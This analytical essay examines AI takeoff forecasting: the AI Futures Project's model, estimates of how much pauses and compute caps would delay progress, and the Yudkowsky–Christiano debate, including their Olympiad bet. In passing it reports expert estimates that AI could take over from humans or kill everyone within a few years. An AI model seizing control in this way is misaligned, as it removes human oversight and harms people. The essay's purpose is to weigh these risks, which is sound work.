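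If the figure is right, the miss was probably not just bad luck. The forecast was for a quantity close to the centre of the model, which is meant to work out how much AI speeds up AI research, and the highest probability from any of the three forecasters' versions was 4%. Chance is still a possible explanation, because events with a 4% probability happen one time in 25 on average and the group has published forecasts of many quantities.

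A surprise counts against a model only if some alternative made the result more likely. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that the equations were roughly right, and thought a speedup this large had a 4% chance if they were right and a 20% chance if they were wrong. After seeing the speedup, the forecaster should be about 44% sure of the equations. If the chance was 4% either way, the forecaster should stay at 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why one observation is weak evidence about a model without a specific alternative to compare it with. The closest thing to such an alternative is the AI 2027 scenario, which missed the size of the speedup by only five months even though it came from an older model with known mathematical errors. The older model might have been right about something the newer one dropped, or its errors might have happened to cancel.

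Filtering keeps the model's equations and selects whichever of the forecasters' existing parameter guesses best fit the new figure. This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if only the parameters were at fault. But if the equations are wrong, the filter selects unusual values that compensate for the mistake, and the new forecast may be worse than the original. For example, if nearly complete automation of coding speeds up research more than the model allows, the filtered runs would overestimate AI's research taste and put the Superhuman AI Researcher too early.

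One way to tell these cases apart is to measure AI's research taste directly and see whether it is as good as the surviving runs imply. Another is to wait, and the filtered model is unusually easy to test this way. Half of its runs produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027, while most of the simpler extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. But all of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and the forecasters are urging companies and governments to slow it.

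## What are the models good for if their dates keep moving?

A model with unreliable dates can still help with decisions that don't depend on the exact date. The AI Futures Project makes roughly this case for its own work. Its forecasters find it hard to combine many considerations into an overall view without numbers. For example, if chip production slows in 2029 but AI's research taste improves faster than expected, few people can tell by intuition which effect is larger. The forecasters also say modelling helps them see which arguments deserve the most attention.

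They also guess that extrapolating quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers' speed with the brain's and predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which looks far more plausible now than it did then. But a few forecasters who look good in hindsight are weak evidence, and Hans Moravec used the same method and predicted AGI in 2010.

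A better argument for the models is that people can find mistakes in equations. The AI 2027 forecasters, for example, noticed they had assumed that new ideas don't get harder to find. Someone relying on a hunch might never have noticed they were making the same assumption.

People can also use a model to check their explanations. Thomas Kwa changed the AI Futures Model's setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. This setting mainly concerns the period before the Automated Coder, but raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the model's builders suspected that the takeoff was slower only because it started later, when chip supply was growing more slowly. Using a different setting to produce the same late start gave the same takeoff length, 4 years and 2 months, which supported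 this explanation. This is a finding about the model, and AI might not behave the same way.

The forecasters adjust the model's output by judgement, and they trust it least on takeoff speed. In December 2025 the model's dates were later than Kokotajlo's intuition suggested. He mostly went with the model's dates, then added another year. By November 2026 he again expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so his intuition may have been closer this time.

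### A six-week delay that buys two or three days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thought the true figure was slightly higher.

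The estimate is so small mainly because it assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding improvements, and the new model can use them when its training starts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for a company that pauses its large training runs. The company might catch up completely with where it would have been, or it might resume at its old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the result to fall in between but doesn't know where. For a six-week pause, the extremes are delays of 0 and 42 days, so 2 to 3 days is close to complete catch-up.

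The company still loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers. If the new model would make research 7% faster, going without it for six weeks sets research back a little under three days. If it would double the speed of research, the delay is 21 days. The estimate therefore assumes that the next model is only a modest improvement. That assumption is reasonable if progress is smooth, but it would be badly wrong if the next model crossed an important threshold.

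The group has also estimated the effects of other policies. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research that improves AI, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to such research. Its estimate uses a 15% cap, and the company in its illustration starts at 64%.

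| Policy | Event postponed | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 weeks |
| Same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 months |
| Same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
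| Cap computing power for research at 15% from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model throughout the takeoff. Gould and Bostock got broadly similar results for waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement suggests that the calculations are right but doesn't independently confirm the equations.

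Differences like these can be more reliable than the dates they come from. If the forecasters have set the Automated Coder's threshold too low, the dates with and without the delay are both too early by nearly the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the error. But the two errors have to be very similar. If each date is typically wrong by a year and the errors have a correlation of 0.99, the difference is still typically wrong by 1.7 months. Reducing that to five days requires a correlation of 0.9999. Errors from a misplaced threshold might be that closely correlated, but a mistake about how much researchers depend on the newest model affects one run much more than the other, so subtraction doesn't remove it.

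Comparisons between policies can hold up even when the assumed risk changes, as a model of a different question shows. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers an AI company that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The benefit is 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, but in both the policy comes within a point of the best one tested that also cuts capability research. If the rest of Gan's model is right, someone choosing between the two policies wouldn't need to know the original risk.

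The most important conclusions about delay also leave room for error. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain 126 days. If the true figure is twice that, the wait would still gain less than nine months. If the six-week delay gains five times as long as estimated, that is still only 10 to 15 days. A policymaker can reasonably conclude that neither measure alone would gain a year, without trusting the exact estimates.

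Part of this should soon be testable. If the delayed model is about as capable as the old trend predicts for its later release date, that supports catch-up. If it is about six weeks behind that trend, the estimate was probably too low. One model's scores may be too noisy to distinguish these outcomes, though.

### Four objections

A figure of 126 days looks far more precise than the guesses behind it justify. But this is mostly a problem of presentation, and rounding to four months and giving the range would fix much of it. Lifland describes his figures for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions. Saying only that a policy would help "a bit" avoids false precision, but readers can't tell whether that means two days or two months.

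A more worrying problem is that modellers can choose assumptions that match what they already believe. Using what he considers the best current data, Naam found in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think an intelligence explosion is likely in 2027. When people who have thought carefully about the same question disagree this much, their conclusions clearly depend heavily on the choice of model. The best reply is that the modelling choices are public, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

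ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, did exactly that. The AI Futures Model treats research taste as one skill, which improves by 3 standard deviations (a measure based on how much human researchers differ) per year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin separates the ability to tell whether a small-scale result will hold at full scale from the ability to tell whether a better score means a better model. The second is harder to train, because it is hard to check, so ronbodkin has it improve by only 0.5 standard deviations a year. AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything then arrives in February 2029. With both skills improving at the original rate, it arrives in June 2027, almost the same as in the AI Futures Model.

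The 0.5 figure is a guess, so this isn't strong evidence for 2029. But it is a good example of an error that every simulation could share, however many the forecasters run.

Forecasters can try to correct for shared errors by hand. Lifland moved the AI 2027 timelines model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and was later glad he had. In December 2025 he moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The next big surprise, METR's study of Anthropic, suggested an earlier date. Widening the range at both ends is safer than moving the middle, because nobody knows whether an undiscovered mistake has made the forecast too early or too late.

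Headlines often leave out the forecasters' range. The AI Futures Project itself titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but in the text, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI outperforming top experts at nearly everything before 2028 at 35–65%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo making the claim in that title, but also reported that most people in the field thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

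In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warns readers not to treat such forecasts as assurances and to be ready for life to be mostly normal in 2029. If it is, he thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, but not all of it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion in 2027 and another gives 5%. If none happens, that counts only modestly against the first forecaster, because the second gave that outcome just 1.9 times the probability (95% versus 50%). An explosion would count more against the second, who gave it a tenth of the probability that the first did.

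### Trends, small models and large models

The simplest alternative to a model like the AI Futures Project's is to extend a trend. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. This method involves few choices, so forecasters can't easily adjust the result to suit their intuitions, and anyone can check it. It can also work when nobody understands what causes the trend. But it can't predict when the trend will change. If chip supply slows down, the forecaster finds out only when the data depart from the line, though it is then easy to fit a new one.

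A small structural model lets a forecaster work out the consequences of a change before it happens. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which then grows only 8-fold in two years. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. If AI systems doing research became the main source of progress, extrapolating the old trend might predict growth that is too slow, and this model would do no better.

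Kwa's eight-parameter model does include automation, and it is small enough for him to test each assumption in turn. METR's note on the model reports that the median date for 99% automation is still 2034 even if ideas get harder to find much faster than he expects (a β of 0.9). The date moves past 2036 only if β is high and automation is also slow. This result is useful to people who think one pessimistic assumption is enough to rule out an early date, though it holds only within Kwa's equations.

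A large model can include more of the ways the process might change. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added to their model the training run a company needs before it can use its software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts. A model without training runs would be little use for estimating the effect of delaying one. But each addition requires more guesses and makes the model harder to check. Kwa, who forecasts AI progress himself, couldn't find all the equations of the original AI Futures Model in one place, and felt he had a decent understanding of it only after about an hour with two of its builders. And if the process changes in a way a model's builders didn't anticipate, some combination of its many parameters may still fit the new data, which makes the failure harder to notice.

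Nobody has yet shown that the large model predicts dates better than the other two. It is more useful for comparing policies, because a trend line has nothing to represent a waiting period or a cap.

### Tests a useful model should pass

Forecasters should say in advance which results would count against their model. Kokotajlo partly did this in December 2025, when he said he would expect earlier dates if AI revenue quadrupled in 2026 and later ones if it only doubled. He didn't expect much evidence about takeoff within a year, but METR's study of Anthropic came out ten months later. The August forecasts were at least specific enough to show that METR's result was a surprise. They would have been more useful if the forecasters had also said which equation they would change after such a miss.

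They should also report how the answer varies when the equations change. The agreement between the August update's three methods is no evidence about the speed of takeoff, because the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the later stages are the same in all three. Readers would learn more about takeoff speed from a version with two kinds of research taste, published beside the standard one. Similarly, an estimate of a policy's effect could include results for both strong and weak catch-up.

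Finally, a complicated model should beat a simple trend at predicting results that neither was fitted to. Forecasters could publish both predictions each quarter and later compare the probabilities each gave to the actual result. If the model's probability is twice the trend's five times in a row, the evidence favours the model by 32 to 1, provided the results are independent. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because one unexpected acceleration can affect several quarters. The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher would supply only one result, and probably too late to be useful. Figures that companies could report regularly, such as the share of research tasks they have automated, would be much better for this test.

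## What can a qualitative forecast still claim?

Instead of modelling a takeoff, Yudkowsky made only qualitative predictions. In 2008 Phil Goetz, a commenter on "Hard Takeoff", doubted that even those were justified. If nobody can predict the trajectory, Goetz asked, why not just say "I don't know what will happen"? Yudkowsky had called a gentle takeoff unlikely because it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Goetz thought that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't claim this, or that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months.

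Yudkowsky answered that these are different problems. Predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is hard, he argued, but it is easier to estimate the size of the "keyhole", the small region of space it would have to pass through in order to hit Earth. If the keyhole is tiny, the asteroid will probably miss it. He thought that a takeoff on a human timescale was a similarly small target, and that an AI would improve either so slowly that it seemed stuck or so fast that it exploded. He added that people mistake their own keyhole for the whole universe, although most of the universe is far too hot or too cold to live in.

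### How wide is the keyhole?

The chance that an asteroid passes through a keyhole depends on the keyhole's size and on how uncertain the asteroid's path is. Suppose the keyhole is 600 metres wide and the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line 6,000 kilometres long. The chance of hitting the keyhole is 1 in 10,000. If the line is only 1,200 metres long, the chance is 1 in 2. Astronomers can work out the length of the line from their observations and the laws of motion. A takeoff forecaster similarly needs a probability distribution over the possible laws of growth.

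The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the first doubling of AI capability takes a year and that the doubling ratio stays constant. A takeoff counts as gentle if its last doubling takes between a month and ten years.

| Length of takeoff | Ratios that make it gentle | Chance if the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 | Chance if it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 |
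|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 0.76 to 1.29 | 53% | 100% |
| 30 doublings (about a billionfold) | 0.92 to 1.08 | 16% | 82% |

Yudkowsky's claim looks reasonable for a billionfold increase and a wide spread of ratios. With a shorter takeoff or a narrower spread, a gentle takeoff is more likely than not. So "a gentle takeoff is unlikely" is a rough quantitative claim. It could still be right, but anyone who makes it has to defend the spread of ratios they assume. Lifland's simulations also produce intermediate takeoffs. In about one in six, AI takes between one and three years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

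Growth in computing power further widens the range of returns to research, *r*, that lead to steady software growth. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers rises with both software efficiency and the supply of chips. If *r* is below 1 and the chip supply is fixed, progress keeps slowing down. But if the chip supply grows at a constant rate, software efficiency settles into steady growth at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that rate. With Kwa's figure of 2.6-fold hardware growth a year, software efficiency ends up doubling about every three years if *r* is 0.2, every nine months if it is 0.5, every two months if it is 0.8 and every month if it is 0.9.

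If the supply of chips is fixed, steady exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, which would be a strange coincidence, but any value below 1 allows it if the supply is growing. A growing supply makes little difference in a takeoff lasting a few months, because the number of chips barely changes in that time. If AI also sped up chip production, the range of *r* values that give steady growth would shrink.

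Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* raises a related doubt about the comparison with a reactor. A chain reaction dies out below the critical point, but an AI keeps the improvements it has already made. Any AI that can consistently find more of them is "critical" in some sense, even if each one takes years. So there may be no sharp line between an AI that is stuck and one that explodes, only a wide range of speeds. An AI could still level off, as the compiler did, if its improvements kept getting smaller.

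Goetz also answered that AI starts out on a human timescale, because people do the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and it then depends on the human economy for its parts. He was only questioning the trajectory for the first year or decade. His point about the timescale seems right, and it weakens the comparison with temperatures in the universe, since it is no coincidence that AI research begins at roughly the speed of human research. Yudkowsky's reply works better for the later part of a takeoff, when AI has had many doublings to exceed that speed.

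### A test for gradual takeoff

The main qualitative forecast against a hard takeoff is in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so Christiano expects somebody to build slightly less capable AI before anyone builds incredibly capable AI. The less capable AI would already transform the world. He offers a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It now doubles roughly every 25 years.

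This qualitative forecast is good in that it could clearly fail. It gives no dates, but a one-year doubling of world output without an earlier four-year doubling would refute it. History mostly supports it. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The most likely case it found was between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, for which the data are very rough.

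The test counts some extremely fast takeoffs as slow, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do everything people can and AI output triples every year. Over four years, AI goes from producing about 1% as much as people do to producing as much as they do, which roughly doubles total output. The next year, AI produces three times as much as people, and total output doubles within a year for the first time. With a little ordinary growth, output fully doubles in the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% to three-quarters of the world economy in five years.

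If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. By then, total output has grown by only about half in the previous four years, or about 70% with ordinary growth of 3% a year, so the takeoff counts as fast. The line between slow and fast therefore falls between tripling and quadrupling, although the two would feel much the same to most people. This example supports Larsen's view, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, that the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff are too unclear to rely on heavily in these debates.

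### What each side's view rules out

In a long online conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky rejected the test. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He agreed that there would be precursors, but thought they might not matter. For example, an almost critical nuclear reactor existed an hour before the first critical one, and the Wright brothers built prototypes before the *Flyer* that weren't just slower versions of a working aeroplane. He also expected regulators to keep useful AI out of most of the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes years.

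Christiano, a gradualist, preferred to talk about the speed of AI research. He predicted that AI would at some point make the whole field move twice as fast. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three. Those numbers give a doubling ratio of 0.5, and at that ratio all the remaining doublings would fit into a year.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the speed of AI progress and what would go on the vertical axis. He also thought that the early milestones in Christiano's forecast could arrive in many ways that didn't lead to the rest of it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted crazy things at the end but nothing unusual beforehand, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out.

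Yudkowsky's model did rule out one of Christiano's expectations, that trillions of dollars would go into research on AI and its hardware before the end. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited". At the time, Christiano estimated annual spending at about $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for hardware. Spending has since risen a long way toward what Christiano expected, but nobody in the conversation set a figure and a date that would have settled the disagreement.

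They also disagreed about how long AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it became great at it. Yudkowsky guessed a month, or possibly an hour. Astral Codex Ten suggested he was assuming that progress comes in jumps, so that AI helps a little, better AI helps no more than that, and then superintelligence arrives. But there do seem to be levels of ability at which someone can do most of the research but not all of it, since in many laboratories interns do much of the work while a brilliant professor solves the hardest problems.

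The acceleration at Anthropic is decent evidence for this. According to METR, AI has been speeding up research there since late 2025 while people still direct the work, and that is already much longer than a month. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI helping people with research isn't yet the self-improving AI he had in mind. That reply is consistent with his 2008 posts, but it also means the evidence so far can hardly count against him.

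### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would resolve before a takeoff. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

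Yudkowsky won the bet, as Christiano has confirmed. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-medal score at the IMO. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it.

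Yudkowsky gave the event a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the fact that it happened favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's judgement twice as much as Christiano's on this sort of question, which is a modest change. If the event had not happened, the odds would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1.

Christiano wrote beforehand that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That update makes sense only if he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. He also wrote that a surprise in machine theorem-proving would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields, because theorem-proving had received little money and had almost no trend to extrapolate. A commenter who had set Olympiad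 problems noted that luck mattered too, since in some years most of the problems are of types that a specialised program can solve mechanically.

The result of Yudkowsky's bet is stronger evidence about how soon AI would be good at mathematics than about the shape of a takeoff, because a smooth but steep improvement would have won it for him just as easily as a sudden jump.

### Gradual but soon

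Christiano's views in November 2026 show that a takeoff can be called "gradual" and still be fast. In his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said there was a high risk that AI would take over from humans within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also said that nobody could calculate this risk with a quantitative model, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion.

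In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He thought such a transition was very unlikely to look smooth. He was happy with many of his old predictions, but said his most obvious mistake was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it did.

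These statements put his 2018 forecast at some risk. World output grows by only about 12% in four years at an ordinary 3% a year. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The forecast might survive if AI took several years to build the factories and power stations needed for very rapid growth. But people could lose control of AI long before then, and the test would show nothing unusual until afterwards.

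His reasoning about research speed has held up better than his test of world output. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he, like Pachocki at OpenAI, thinks machine learning could see the same surge as mathematics, partly because machine learning is getting far more attention and money. None of this requires a discontinuity, since smooth progress can still be too fast for any government to keep up with.

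### Easy and hard predictions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of the 2008 position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the date of a new technology and the route to it are usually hard to predict, but the outcome is sometimes easy. Similarly, a beginner playing against a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

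The chess prediction is easy partly because people have watched chess programs beat beginners many times. Nobody has watched a takeoff, so an easy prediction about one has to rest on theory, and people may disagree about which predictions are easy. The distinction between easy and hard predictions is still useful because it separates claims that need a full trajectory from claims that don't.

*The Problem*, an essay on the danger of extinction from AI, argues that AI progress won't stop at human level. That is a fairly easy prediction, since machines already far exceed people at arithmetic and chess and there is no obvious reason for a general limit at our level. It also predicts that AI with human-level generality will probably lead "quickly" to superintelligence. This is much harder to support, because the speed depends on the returns to research, the supply of chips and the other factors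 that modellers disagree about.

### Qualitative claims and what supports them

It therefore helps to sort qualitative claims by the kind of support they need. The examples below are all about takeoff.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Automating AI research makes AI improve faster than it otherwise would | A company automates most of its research and improves no faster than a similar company that relies on people |
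| Order of events | AI greatly speeds up human researchers before it can replace them | AI goes straight from making little difference to doing all the research |
| Upper bound | The world's stock of AI chips grows less than tenfold in the first year of a takeoff | A count of chips that shows tenfold growth or more |
| Lower bound | AI's general abilities can rise well above the best humans' | AI stays near the human level for decades, despite far more chips and research |
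| Exclusion of a narrow range | Successive doublings don't all take nearly the same time | Ten ratios in a row between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Conditional | If AI does all the research, chips are fixed and *r* stays above 1, progress accelerates | All the conditions hold and progress slows down |

A claim about direction is easy to support when there is only one cause to consider. For example, more good researchers should produce more improvements, so automating research should help. Such a claim is much harder to support when two causes have opposite effects. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes Garicano and Imas's finding that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has required more research spending. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is larger, and nobody can tell without estimating both. "AI will help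 AI research" is therefore a safe qualitative claim, but "each doubling will be shorter than the last" is partly quantitative.

Claims about the order of events need a reason for that order. Christiano predicted in 2021 that bad coding assistants would come first, then slightly better ones, and that they would make coding much faster before the end. So far he has been right. His reason was that companies sell whatever is useful, so they don't wait for AI that can do the whole job. But the order of events doesn't determine the time between them. Even if AI that speeds up researchers arrives before AI that replaces them, the gap might be five years or, as Yudkowsky suggested, an hour.

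One commenter on "Hard Takeoff" pointed out that a lower limit on the growth curve could be enough to show that a takeoff was inevitable, even if the curve itself was unknown. Suppose someone could prove that the first doubling will take at most a year and that each later one will take at most 0.9 times as long as the one before. Capability would then rise a thousandfold within six and a half years, even if growth was uneven. Nobody has such a proof, and it is still hard to measure the ratio well enough to get one. Upper bounds on the supply of physical goods such as chips have better support, because factories take years to build.

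The claim that an outcome will fall outside a narrow range is the weakest kind in the table, because it depends on how probability is spread around that range. Yudkowsky used this kind of claim to argue against gentle takeoffs.

People who disagree about the future can still agree on a conditional claim. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) holds that its framework, in which AI spreads through society much as earlier technologies did, is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky could accept most of that claim and still expect the discontinuity. But the exception can be used to excuse any failed prediction. If AI transformed the economy in three years, defenders of the framework could say that a discontinuity must have happened, so they would need to specify in advance what counts as one.

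### Why "AI go FOOM" is hard to refute

"Hard Takeoff" ends with a qualitative prediction, "AI go FOOM". The prediction has no date, starting condition or minimum speed, so the 18 years without a takeoff since publication don't contradict it, and another 50 wouldn't either.

The claim would be clearly right if an AI improved itself from human level to superintelligence over a weekend, but no outcome would show it to be wrong. As Astral Codex Ten observed of the 2021 debate, a world of steady growth and a world of steady growth followed by sudden death look the same until everyone is dead. Ordinary progress therefore can't do much to confirm or weaken the claim.

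A deadline partly fixes this. According to Noahpinion, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the Singularity would happen between 2005 and 2030. That range is very wide, but the prediction can be checked in 2031. A starting condition may be better still, because it separates the takeoff's speed from its start date. For example, one could predict that within two years of the first AI that can do all of a leading company's research without people, AI will outperform the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, unless somebody deliberately prevents it. This is still fairly loose, but three years of fully automated research without superintelligence would refute it.

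Yudkowsky has sometimes supplied such conditions. In a comment on the Olympiad bet, he listed events that would count against him because he thought them more likely in Christiano's world than in his own. They included the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single AI model. But Christiano also thought that nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had already faced the danger from AI, so the list separated the two views less than it seemed to.

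### Acting on a forecast without dates

Many decisions need only a rough lower limit on a probability. Suppose it costs $1 billion to prepare for a fast takeoff, and the preparation would prevent $1 trillion of damage if one happened. The preparation is worth paying for if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 0.1%. Christiano's estimate of one in three and a sceptic's 2% lead to the same decision, so the two don't need to settle their dispute first. A qualitative forecast must still show that the chance isn't negligible.

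Astral Codex Ten explains that people can prepare for slow and fast takeoffs in different ways. In a slow takeoff, there is time to test AI that is slightly below human level and to learn from mistakes. Many companies and governments will affect the outcome, so it helps to build the ability to influence them. In a fast takeoff, the safety methods that exist at the start have to work the first time, so researchers should develop them in advance. Astral Codex Ten concludes that people are uncertain enough to prepare for both, and should worry about which is more likely only where there are real trade-offs.

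Mowshowitz applies the same rule to dates. A good plan has to allow for drastic events in 2027 and include a fallback in case the crucial events don't happen that year. A safety researcher could follow this by working on something that would be useful within months while keeping a longer project going.

Claims about order and conditional claims can also support plans that take effect when a measurement passes a set level. If AI will speed up researchers before it replaces them, a government can require companies to report the speedup and decide now what it will do when the figure passes some level. The government can make this plan without knowing the date of either stage, but it needs an estimate of the time between them. Reports every three months are useful if that gap is two years and nearly useless if it is six weeks.

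Qualitative claims help least when preparing for one outcome makes another worse. Goetz gave an example in 2008. Suppose a dangerous situation has a 90% chance of occurring, and a strategy would raise people's chance of surviving it from zero to 1%. In the other 10% of cases, the strategy would kill people who would otherwise have survived. It adds 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and takes away 10. Someone who knew only that the dangerous situation was more likely might well have chosen the strategy.
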